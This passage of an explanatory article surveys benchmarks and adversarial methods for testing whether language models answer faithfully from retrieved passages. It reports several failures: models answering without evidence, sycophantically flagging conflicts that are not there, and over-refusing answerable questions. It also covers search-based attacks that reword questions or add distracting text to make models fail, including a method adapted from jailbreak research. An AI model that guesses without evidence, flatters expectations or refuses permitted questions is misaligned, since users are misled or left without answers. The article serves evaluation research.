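If the two kinds of error were unrelated, GPT-4 would have failed on both passages for only about 3% of questions. The actual rate was higher, which suggests that some errors come from something the two versions share, such as a difficult question, an unclear supporting sentence or a faulty expected answer, rather than from the added material.

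Requiring both answers to be correct is reasonable if the aim is to test whether a model answers consistently. But adding a third enriched passage could lower the score and could never raise it, so the score means little without the number of versions tested. The same applies to AddSent, which keeps the worst result from up to five versions.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that swapping answers and enriching passages expose different weaknesses. They attributed the passage to a speaker called Bob and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion", a wording meant to make models follow the passage. On Natural Questions, this raised GPT-4's zero-shot normalised accuracy from 84.73% to 85.52% with swapped answers, but lowered it from 73.55% to 62.36% with enriched passages. The wording can lead a model to prefer the passage when it conflicts with the model's memory. It does not help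 the model find the right sentence, but that does not explain why accuracy fell with enriched passages.

### What makes a passage distracting

ReEval's scores do not show which kinds of added material cause errors. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, developed a way to measure this for individual passages. They give a model a question *q* and an irrelevant passage *p*, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it answers anyway:

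DE<sub>*q*</sub>(*p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

The measure ranges from 0, when the model is certain to decline, to 1, when it is certain to answer. A model may also answer because it remembers the fact, so the measure is used mainly to compare passages for the same question.

They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of distracting passage:

- A related-topic passage stays close to the subject without answering the question. Asked when Abraham Lincoln was born, the model might receive his son's date of birth.
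- A hypothetical passage describes circumstances in which the answer would be different, such as fifth-anniversary customs in ancient Rome.
- A negation passage mentions a wrong answer and denies it.
- A modal passage presents a wrong answer as uncertain, using words such as "may have".

On average, modal passages were the most distracting of the four types and related-topic passages the least. A wrong answer to the question seems to do more harm than a fact about a related topic, even when the passage hedges the wrong answer. Irrelevant passages that a search program ranked highly were also among the most distracting. Better search can therefore make its remaining mistakes more harmful, since an irrelevant passage that a good search program ranks highly is also likely to mislead the model.

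Amiraz and colleagues tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on Natural Questions, placing distracting passages beside the correct one. Weakly distracting passages, with an effect below 0.2, lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Strongly distracting passages, with an effect above 0.8, lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. They reduced the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, from 81.1% to 75.2%.

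In one case, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage says it is a misconception that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, still answered with that film. The same passages tended to distract all seven models, so the effect depends heavily on the passage and not just on one model's weaknesses.

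*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. Language models assign higher probabilities to words that have already appeared in the prompt, even random ones. A distracting context could make such a word 10 to 100 times more probable. But these words typically started with probabilities between 0.001% and 0.1%, so even a 100-fold increase would bring them to about 10% at most, which is rarely enough to displace an answer the model is confident about. The effect was stronger when the added text was false.

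Added text is not always harmful. *Llama See, Llama Do* found that relevant additions could help, for instance by clarifying an ambiguous question. *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved the answers.

### Distraction in reasoning models

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which lets them compare documents and discard irrelevant ones. Results differ across studies on how much this helps.

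In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave small open models 18 documents, two of which contained the facts needed for the answer. Without a reasoning step, the models often overlooked the right documents. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining facts, Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly when both documents were near the beginning, but only 18.7% when both were in the middle. Telling the models which two documents to use raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points when those documents were near the end, so part of the problem was finding the evidence. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, it did as well with the 16 distracting documents included as with the two correct ones alone.

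*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects, including on MuSiQue. The table gives three reasoning models' scores without distractors and with documents chosen to look relevant. MultihopRAG also requires combining facts, and SealQA consists of questions that its makers revised until leading models failed.

| Tested model | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue | SealQA |
|---|---|---|---|
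| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 | 60.4 → 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 | 60.4 → 37.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points on the first two datasets and almost nothing on the third, while the other two models lost most on the third. A general ability to resist distraction would not produce this pattern. The results also provide little evidence about model-written distractors, because Lee and colleagues generated distractors for their reasoning and alignment tasks but used the ones that came with the original datasets for question answering.

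The content of the distracting documents may explain part of the disagreement. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) varied the content while keeping the amount of text roughly equal, using 144 questions about facts that change quickly. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% correctly from the right documents alone and 64.6% when outdated pages surrounded them.

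Accuracy fell to 55.6% when some of the surrounding pages answered a slightly different question. Hu and colleagues found these pages by having a language model change a condition in the question, for example from "worldwide" to "in the United States", and then searching for real pages that answered the new version. This resembles the first step of AddSent, but uses a real page instead of an invented sentence. For a question about the most Album of the Year wins, one such page names Taylor Swift, who holds the record only among artists. The accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, fell less, from 70.1% to 61.8%.

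The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few questions. For GPT-5.4-mini, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the outdated and mixed pages runs from 1.4 to 16.7 points. In a smaller test with 64 questions, neither the number of outdated pages (5 to 20) nor the position of the right document made a significant difference. Fabricated documents that contradicted the right ones lowered scores far more, to 43.1% for GPT-5.4-mini.

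Hu and colleagues also examined errors that GPT-5.4 made while searching the web itself. They first repeated each failed question with only the right documents. If the model then answered correctly, they put those documents back among the other search results and asked again. They counted a wrong answer this time as distraction, since the model had just answered correctly from the same evidence. GPT-5.4 failed one of these two tests in 89% of the errors they reviewed. For the leading models they studied, distraction was the more common failure.

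## Removing the evidence or adding a contrary document

Answer swapping and context enriching both leave one right answer. A tester can also edit the material so that no single answer is right. If the tester removes the opening date from the passage about the Forth Bridge, the model should reply that the passage doesn't give the date. If one document dates the opening to 1890 and another to 1902, the model should reply that they disagree. In both cases, answering with a date from memory is wrong even if the date is true. A model that never answers anything would still pass, so a good test also has to catch models that decline too often.

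### When a passage is sufficient

To build such a test, researchers need a rule for deciding whether a passage contains an answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, give one that does not depend on knowing the true answer. For a question *Q* and a passage *C*:

*C* is sufficient for *Q* if and only if some *A*′ is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*.

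"Plausible" means that *A*′ could be an answer to the question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a location. The answer need not be true, so a passage that dates the bridge to 1902 is sufficient even if that date is wrong. A passage is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, as when the date is missing or two dates conflict.

Applying the rule can take some general knowledge. In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the passage places Ali in Paris. The passage is insufficient because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

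Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to check unaltered datasets. It labelled 55.4% of the sampled MuSiQue passages insufficient, so a seed case may lack the necessary evidence before anyone edits it. The models they tested still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when given insufficient passages. Memory probably explains most of these answers, but a model can also guess, with a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, or combine part of an inference from the passage with a part it already has. A correct answer from an insufficient passage is therefore weak evidence that the model had memorized that answer.

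### Deleting the answer

FaithEval, the benchmark with the passage about magnetic wood, also has about 2,400 unanswerable cases, built from the same ten open-book datasets as its fabricated answers. GPT-4o was instructed to change each passage so that it no longer supported the original answer. It could add sentences to keep the text coherent, and paragraphs unrelated to the answer served as distractors. In one case, the question is whether more people in Dallas commuted by carpool or by public transport in 2009, but the passage has figures only for 2015.

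In 2024, Ming and colleagues tested 18 models with a prompt that told them to reply "unknown" if the passage did not contain the information. All 18 still scored lower than on the original passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 points. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, had the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replied "unknown" in 62.1% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 59.7%.

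Strict grading explains part of the result for Phi-3-medium. Its score of 7.4% includes only replies containing the word "unknown". When the researchers also accepted phrases such as "no information" and "unclear", the score rose to 25.3%, still 50 points below its score on the originals. The looser list included the word "not", which can also appear in an ordinary answer, so 25.3% may be slightly too high. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the looser rule added less than a point, because their failures were mostly real answers rather than refusals worded differently.

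Scores also varied between datasets. GPT-4o abstained on 81.2% of the HotpotQA cases but only 18.0% of the SearchQA cases, which pair quiz-show questions with search results. A likely cause is that the model answered from memory, since quiz-show questions make sense without a passage and it may well know the answers.

Asking models to explain their answers raised scores, and the best model reached 71.8%. But the prompt asked for a brief answer before the reasoning, so the written reasoning could not have guided the answer. Part of the gain may come from the grading, because the grader accepted any reply that mentioned "unknown", and a longer reply has more chances to do so.

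### Adding a document that disagrees

Most models could answer from FaithEval's fabricated passages when given those passages alone. In the main task, Ming and colleagues joined each of these roughly 1,500 passages to its original and prompted models to reply "conflict" if the material contained conflicting information or several answers. In one case, the two documents give different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*.

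| Tested model (2024) | Replied "unknown" when the answer was missing | Replied "conflict" when documents disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6% | 24.9% |
| Phi-3-medium | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o detected contradictions far more reliably than gaps. One possible reason is that both conflicting statements appear in the text, in two otherwise nearly identical documents, while a model has to check every sentence to confirm a gap. But Gemma 2 27B showed the reverse pattern, so the two tasks probably require different abilities.

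A model that replied "conflict" to every question would score 100% on this task, so Ming and colleagues checked for false alarms by giving the two best models the same instruction with normal passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. On DROP, a dataset of questions that often require arithmetic, Claude's accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. The researchers call this sycophancy, meaning a model adjusts its replies to what the user seems to expect.

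A loss of five points can matter if conflicts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions come with conflicting documents. At these rates, Claude would flag about 47 of the conflicts, but the instruction would also lead it to answer about 48 fewer of the other 950 questions correctly.

### The same question with and without its evidence

Ming and colleagues made this check for only two models. PFaithBench, a benchmark from October 2026 that Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, makes it part of every test case. It pairs each question and its answer with two passages, one that is sufficient to answer the question and one minimally edited so that it isn't. One question asks when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The sufficient passage mentions the beginnings of compulsory education "in Massachusetts in 1852", and the edited passage is identical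 except that it omits those four words.

The benchmark has 3,344 pairs in four sets:

- The multi-hop set has 1,000 questions that require facts from several passages. The researchers replaced one of the necessary passages with an irrelevant one.
- The single-hop set has 762 questions from SQuAD. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, removed or blurred the supporting information.
- The other two sets have 791 questions each and come from ConFiQA, the benchmark that moved Kyiv to South America. One starts from its true passages and the other from its false ones, with Qwen3-32B again removing the evidence.

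The prompt tells models to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it is insufficient. Another model then sorts each reply into correct (C), wrong (W) or abstaining (IDK). If *y*⁺ is the reply to the sufficient passage and *y*⁻ the reply to the damaged one, the main measures are:

| Measure | Formula | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over-answering | P(*y*⁻ ∈ {C, W}) | Answers from damaged passages |
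| Over-abstention | P(*y*⁺ = IDK) | Abstentions on sufficient passages |
| Leakage | P(*y*⁻ = C) | Expected answers from damaged passages |
| Decision accuracy (DFAcc) | P(*y*⁺ ∈ {C, W} and *y*⁻ = IDK) | Pairs where the model answers only from the sufficient passage |
| Strict accuracy (SFAcc) | P(*y*⁺ = C and *y*⁻ = IDK) | The same pairs, if the answer is also correct |

In an invented example, ten questions are each paired with a sufficient passage and a damaged one. Model A always answers, and gets nine of the ten questions right when given the sufficient passage. Model B always abstains. Model C answers eight questions from the sufficient passages, seven of them correctly, and abstains on six of the damaged ones. It answers five of those six questions when given the sufficient passage, four of them correctly.

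| Model | Correct on sufficient passages | Abstains on damaged passages | Decision accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Model A would score 45% and Model B 50% averaged over all 20 passages, even though neither uses the content of the passage. Both score zero on pairs, because every pair requires one answer and one abstention. Model C loses credit for its sixth abstention because it also abstained on the paired passage that contained the evidence.

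Guessing does not help much either, because a model that answers with probability *p* regardless of the passage has an expected decision accuracy of *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

The leakage measure is less reliable than the others. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that models draw on memory, but it counts only replies that match the expected answer, and in the set built from false passages that answer is false. For example, one sufficient passage gives the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan. With that sentence removed, Llama 3.3 70B answered Spanish, which is true. The researchers present this as a typical case of leakage, but their formula does not count it because the expected answer is Catalan. Its reply also cited her birth in Havana, which the passage mentions, as the basis for inferring Spanish. The model may therefore have combined a clue in the text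 with general knowledge, as in some of the cases that Joren and colleagues describe.

### Most models answer too often

Zhang and colleagues report results for 39 models, but only 27 are distinct because they count a model's reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately. On average over the four sets, 34 of the 39 over-answered more often than they over-abstained, though the researchers report 35. The clearest exception was OLMo 3 7B, which answered from 12% of the damaged passages but declined to answer from 48% of the sufficient ones.

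Of the twelve Qwen models that can run with or without a reasoning mode, ten over-answered more when it was on. The table shows four of the twelve.

| Model | Over-answering, reasoning off → on | Over-abstention, off → on | Strict accuracy, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.44% → 41.23% | 26.62% → 6.16% | 50.58% → 45.46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.13% → 17.32% | 5.58% → 8.63% | 52.52% → 64.38% |
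| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.38% → 53.52% | 5.56% → 3.35% | 53.78% → 34.64% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.85% → 56.56% | 6.39% → 2.12% | 55.18% → 33.76% |

Reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on the sufficient passages from 78.5% to 81.4%, but it also made the model twice as likely to answer without evidence. A test with only sufficient passages would have shown only the improvement. Qwen3.5-9B over-answered less with reasoning, and had the highest strict accuracy of all. Its size does not explain this, because over-answering rose sharply in both the 4B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5.

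Every model was prompted to write out its reasoning before the final answer, even with the reasoning mode off. Turning the mode on added the longer reasoning that the model's developers had trained, so the comparison is not between reasoning and no reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that this training may be part of the problem. Reinforcement learning often rewards correct final answers and treats an abstention as a mistake, so guessing scores at least as well as abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) similarly found that reasoning training made models better at answering but worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in reasoning models than in ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

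### Models that PFaithBench leaves out

PFaithBench covers only open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and OLMo series, released up to April 2026. It does not include any GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Mistral model, so its results may not hold for the systems most people use.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on answerable cases that language models had damaged in six ways, such as removing information or adding a contradiction, at three levels of severity. A competent reader can still answer at the lowest level but should refuse at the other two. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right kind of defect. With a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 73.0%. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.1%. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer added less than one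 point.

GPT-4o looked overcautious in RefusalBench and overconfident in FaithEval. In the single-document version of RefusalBench, it missed only 4.3% of the cases that called for a refusal, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. In FaithEval, it answered about 40% of the unanswerable questions. The prompts may explain much of the difference, since FaithEval added one sentence about replying "unknown" while RefusalBench offered a set of refusal codes. The answerable cases in RefusalBench were also slightly damaged, which gave a cautious model some reason to refuse.

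The closest evidence for newer closed models comes from a test with unedited passages. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) included 300 questions about features of the video game Minecraft that were documented only after the document collection was frozen, and 700 questions that were answerable from the collection. Models could use their memory as well as the retrieved text. GPT-5 mini responded to 70.3% of the unanswerable questions by acknowledging that it lacked the information, and it attempted 97.6% of the answerable ones. Gemini 3 Flash had similar rates, 71.3% and 95.1%.

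Some models responded that the thing in the question did not exist, instead of answering or abstaining. When asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides, Qwen3 32B answered that the item was not recognised in the game and would provide none. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because an item missing from old documents may exist now.

Their results on reasoning agree only partly with those from PFaithBench. With retrieved text in the prompt, reasoning lowered Qwen3.5 27B's rate of correct abstention from 36.0% to 15.6% but raised Qwen3 8B's from 35.0% to 63.4%. In PFaithBench, reasoning made both models over-answer more. The effect of reasoning therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

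The two studies of retrieval also appear to conflict because they counted abstentions on different sets of questions. Joren and colleagues counted them on all questions, including those that the passages could answer, where fewer abstentions are an improvement. They found that models abstained less once they received passages, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions falling from 84.1% to 52%. Thakur and colleagues counted only unanswerable questions and found that retrieval raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. Their study is the better guide to whether a related but insufficient passage leads a model to answer, and in their test such passages usually made models more likely to abstain.

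When models could request up to two further rounds of documents, average correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while answer accuracy rose by less than a percentage point.

### Teaching a model when to abstain

Training can easily make a model abstain more often. Trust-Align 3B, a small model fine-tuned for this purpose, abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) warns that a high abstention rate may mean that a model is more cautious but not more useful.

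Zhang and colleagues used their pairs to study what kind of training data avoids this trade-off. They trained small Llama and Qwen models with reinforcement learning. When the passage was damaged, the reward was +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. When the passage was sufficient, the reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.

Models trained only on damaged passages abstained so often that their strict accuracy fell to zero. Two Llama models trained only on sufficient passages answered almost every question, with or without evidence. Strict accuracy was highest when the training data contained about equal numbers of damaged and sufficient passages.

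A model trained on a balanced mix of sufficient and damaged passages can still learn the wrong lesson if the two kinds come from different datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on sufficient passages from the multi-hop data and damaged ones from the single-hop data, then on the reverse combination, and finally on pairs that kept both versions of each question.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Multi-hop: over-answering | Multi-hop: over-abstention | Single-hop: over-answering | Single-hop: over-abstention |
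|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Sufficient multi-hop, damaged single-hop | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Sufficient single-hop, damaged multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both versions of each question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

When trained on mismatched data, the model learned to answer one kind of question and decline the other, largely regardless of whether the evidence was there. Similarly, the earlier reading system learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage. The shortcut also carried over to ConFiQA, which was not in the training data. After learning to answer single-hop questions and decline multi-hop ones, the model gave answers for 83% of the damaged versions of ConFiQA's true passages. Training on both versions reduced that figure to 11%.

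The effect was weaker in Qwen3-4B, which improved on the multi-hop questions even with mismatched data. Its strict accuracy on these questions rose from 32.9% to 60.5% with paired data, and to 45.5% and 47.3% with the two mismatched combinations. Some of the gain from pairing could still come from another shortcut. The same procedure damaged the training and test passages, so a model could learn to recognise traces of an edit, such as an irrelevant passage among related ones. Testing the trained models on passages that were insufficient from the start, like those about Minecraft, would show how much of the improvement depends on such traces.

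## Transfer between models and search against a chosen model

A generator model wrote most of the test cases described so far, each in a single attempt and without access to the tested model's replies. Yu and colleagues use such cases for self-attacks, in which a model answers cases it generated, and cross-attacks, in which it answers cases from another model. A case transfers if models other than its generator also fail on it. Transfer saves money because a cheap model can then write tests for an expensive one.

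A tester can also search against a chosen model by revising a case after each reply until the model fails. The resulting failure rate means something different from one measured without this search.

### One version or the worst of many

Suppose a tester has *N* questions and tries a set *V*<sub>*i*</sub> of valid versions of question *i*. Let fail(*v*) be 1 if the model gets version *v* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. A tester who writes one version *v*<sub>*i*</sub> of each question measures the failure rate on a fixed set of cases:

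*F*<sub>fixed</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> fail(*v*<sub>*i*</sub>)

A tester who searches measures the failure rate on the worst versions found:

*F*<sub>worst</sub> = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max fail(*v*), with the maximum taken over all *v* in *V*<sub>*i*</sub>

Trying more versions of each question can raise the worst-case rate but never lower it. If a model fails at random on 2% of versions, its worst-case rate is 2% with one version per question and 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%, with 50. Real failures cluster on certain questions, so the rise is usually smaller.

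A test can also fall between these two approaches. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) places each irrelevant context from a fixed pool before a maths problem, and counts the problem as solved only if the model answers correctly every time. The pool does not change with the model's answers, so every model faces the same cases. ReEval's paired enriched passages work the same way, with a pool of two.

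### ReEval with other generator models

ChatGPT generated the cases for ReEval's main results. To see how much the choice of generator matters, Yu and colleagues sampled 500 examples from Natural Questions and repeated the process with GPT-4. They also had Alpaca-7B swap answers, but considered context enriching too demanding for it. The table gives unnormalised accuracy by entailment, in percent, with five worked examples in the prompt.

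| Tested model | Swapped by ChatGPT | Swapped by GPT-4 | Swapped by Alpaca-7B | Enriched by ChatGPT | Enriched by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 61.2 | 68.2 | 65.8 | 52.2 | 42.4 |
| ChatGPT | 66.2 | 71.6 | 61.4 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| PaLM | 81.4 | 86.0 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4 | 84.0 | 76.4 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 37.6 |

GPT-4's enriched passages were harder than ChatGPT's for all four models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's skill at summarising several sources, which produces more complex passages. But complexity alone does not explain why GPT-4 lost 37 points on its own passages while PaLM lost only 3 on them.

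The selection of questions may have contributed. If GPT-4 applied ReEval's closed-book filter to its own set, it removed the questions that it could answer from memory, while ChatGPT's set still contained some of them. The prompt also mattered, since GPT-4's score on its own enriched passages rose from 37.6% to 52.4% when the prompt asked for Bob's opinion. GPT-4 could therefore answer some of the questions it had missed.

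With swapped answers, GPT-4's cases were easier than ChatGPT's for the other three models, which scored 5 to 7 points higher on them, perhaps because GPT-4 chose false answers that were easier to accept. Alpaca-7B's cases look hardest for the three larger models, but Yu and colleagues found that it sometimes proposed invalid answers or left the old answer in part of the passage. A weak generator's tests can therefore seem difficult because they are faulty.

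### Are models weakest on their own cases?

Yu and colleagues' figures contradict their claim that all three generator models are most vulnerable to test cases they generated themselves. Alpaca-7B scored 65.8% on its own swapped passages and 61.2% on ChatGPT's. ChatGPT did better on its own enriched passages than on GPT-4's, and among the swapped passages, both ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored lowest on Alpaca-7B's. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since a difference of about 5 points is not clearly meaningful with 500 cases per set.

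Dividing each model's score by the average score of PaLM and Alpaca-7B gives a fairer comparison because it adjusts for the difficulty of each set. PaLM and Alpaca-7B had no part in writing either ChatGPT's cases or GPT-4's. ChatGPT's ratio was 0.93 on both its own swapped passages and GPT-4's. On enriched passages, its ratio was 0.83 on its own and 0.85 on GPT-4's, so it had no particular trouble with its own cases. GPT-4 did relatively worse on its own cases. Its ratio was 1.18 on ChatGPT's swapped passages but 0.99 on its own, and 1.22 on ChatGPT's enriched passages but 0.69 on its own.

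Other research has found the opposite tendency, with models doing better on tests they wrote themselves. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks, including the expected answers. They divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. On average, this ratio was 0.10 higher on a model's own maths benchmark than on one written by people, and 0.06 higher for language understanding. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) also warns that a generated test set may favour the model that wrote it.

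Yuan and colleagues traced most of the advantage to errors in the answer key. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and gets credit for it. These errors accounted for 67% of the measured bias in maths and 80% in language understanding. The choice of topics and the style of the questions accounted for the rest.

ReEval leaves less room for this kind of advantage because people wrote the questions, and the expected answer is either the original one or a false one that the generator planted in the passage. The two results are compatible because a generator that only rewrites passages mostly lacks the advantage it could gain by determining which answers count as correct.

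### Revising a case until the model fails

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, compared a single attempt with a search on the same models. They used multiple-choice questions without passages, so their results show how easily added text disrupts an answer from memory, not how faithfully a model follows a passage. The search works as follows:

1. A generator model adds text to the question, writing one version for each wrong option.
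2. A checker discards versions that change the question's meaning or make it too long.
3. The tested model answers each remaining version several times, which gives a success rate *r*.
4. If *r* is zero, the program saves the version as a successful attack. Otherwise it ranks the version by exp(*α*/*r*) · *d*<sup>−*γ*</sup>, where *d* is its depth in the search and *α* and *γ* are constants.
5. The generator then adds more text to the version with the highest rank, and the process repeats.

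The ranking favours versions that the model already tends to get wrong and penalises long chains of revisions. With the constants that Huang and colleagues chose (*α* = 2, *γ* = 1), the model's success rate affects the ranking much more than the number of revisions does. A version at depth 2 that the model gets right a quarter of the time ranks about 27 times higher than one at depth 1 that it gets right half the time.

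The table shows accuracy on the original questions, on versions from a single prompt that asked for distracting text, and on versions from the search.

| Tested model | Original | Single attempt | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.0% | 76.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 85.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9% | 82.0% | 49.5% |
| Average of seven models | 84.3% | 77.4% | 32.3% |

A single attempt lowered average accuracy by 7 points, and the search lowered it by 52. Because the search looks for failures and keeps the ones it finds, the 52-point drop is not an estimate of how often ordinary distractions cause errors. The method also includes a classifier that skips questions likely to resist attack. In one test, this raised the share of questions on which the search succeeded from 59% to 82% but made the remaining questions less representative.

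Huang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o-mini got 18.5% right on its own cases and 23.5% on GPT-4o's, and conclude that a model is more aware of its own weaknesses. A simpler explanation is that the search in this comparison selected cases that the model generating them had failed. GPT-4o-mini had therefore already failed its own cases, but not necessarily GPT-4o's.

The small gap between the two scores is more informative, because it means cases selected against GPT-4o worked nearly as well on GPT-4o-mini. Cases also transferred from weaker models to stronger ones, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scoring below 50% on cases written by Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model. For any two models, the search could make either both or neither fail on about 82% of questions. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the question and the added text, as Amiraz and colleagues found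 with distracting passages.

Even when test cases found by searching against one model are also hard for others, they are not a fair basis for ranking models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered existing test sets to keep examples that were hard for a chosen model, then tested 18 models on what remained. The filtering disproportionately lowered the scores of systems built on the chosen model, and the ranking depended on which model was chosen. To compare models, a tester should either search against each one with the same number of attempts or test them all on a set that was not selected against any of them.

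### Rewording the question while the passage stays the same

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, apply search to open-book questions. They leave the passage *c* alone and look for a rewording *q*′ of the question *q* that makes the model's reply *y* as unfaithful as possible:

*q*\* = argmax E[*H*(*q*′, *c*, *y*)], over all *q*′ in *A*(*q*)

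*A*(*q*) = {*q*′ : *q* ⇒ *q*′ and *q*′ ⇒ *q*}

*H* is a score for unfaithfulness, and E is its average over the replies the model might give. The set *A*(*q*) contains only rewordings that mean the same as the original, which a language model checks by judging whether each question entails the other.

Two of their methods need only the tested model's replies, so they also work on closed models. The first adapts PAIR, a procedure developed to get models past their safety training:

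1. An attacker model proposes a rewording.
2. The tested model answers it from the unchanged passage.
3. One judge scores the reply for hallucination on five yes-or-no criteria, and another decides whether the two questions are equivalent.
4. The attacker receives a reward and tries again.

The reward is *R* = *S*<sub>hall</sub> − *λ*(1 − *S*<sub>eq</sub>), where *S*<sub>hall</sub> is the hallucination score and *S*<sub>eq</sub> is 1 for an equivalent question and 0 otherwise. The large *λ* heavily penalizes rewordings that change the meaning. The search runs in five parallel streams of ten rounds each.

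The second method, SECA-BB, discards rewordings that are not equivalent and continues from those with the highest hallucination scores, for up to 30 rounds. It adapts *SECA* (2025), which searched for rewordings of multiple-choice questions that made a chosen wrong option more likely.

Sharma and colleagues tested each model on 100 examples per dataset. Their success rate counts only questions that the model first answered faithfully, so it resembles one minus normalised accuracy. FaithEval here means the counterfactual science passages, such as the one about magnetic wood. FailSafeQA contains long financial documents.

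| Tested model | FaithEval, PAIR | FaithEval, SECA-BB | FailSafeQA, PAIR | FailSafeQA, SECA-BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.0% | 52.3% | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.7% | 70.3% | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-chat | 45.7% | 56.8% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 34.9% | 46.7% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 41.5% | 57.1% | 12.2% | 51.1% |

On the third dataset, ANAH-v2, which has shorter passages and easier questions, success rates ranged from 10% to 40%. Every model was most vulnerable on FaithEval, where the passage contradicts what the model probably learned in training. Rewording the question may make a model stop following such a passage and answer from its training instead.

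Before the attack, GPT-5-chat answered 92% of the FaithEval questions faithfully, and GPT-5-mini 72%. Both did better than GPT-4o had on the original version of this task in 2024. Sharma and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, which may have made the passage easier to follow, but the models and the grading also changed.

The results depend heavily on the search method. On FailSafeQA, MiniMax M2.1 was the most robust of the five models against PAIR but the least robust against SECA-BB. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on faithfulness, but a better search could find more failures, so faithfulness under the worst possible rewording may be even lower. They also leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

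### When a refusal counts as a success

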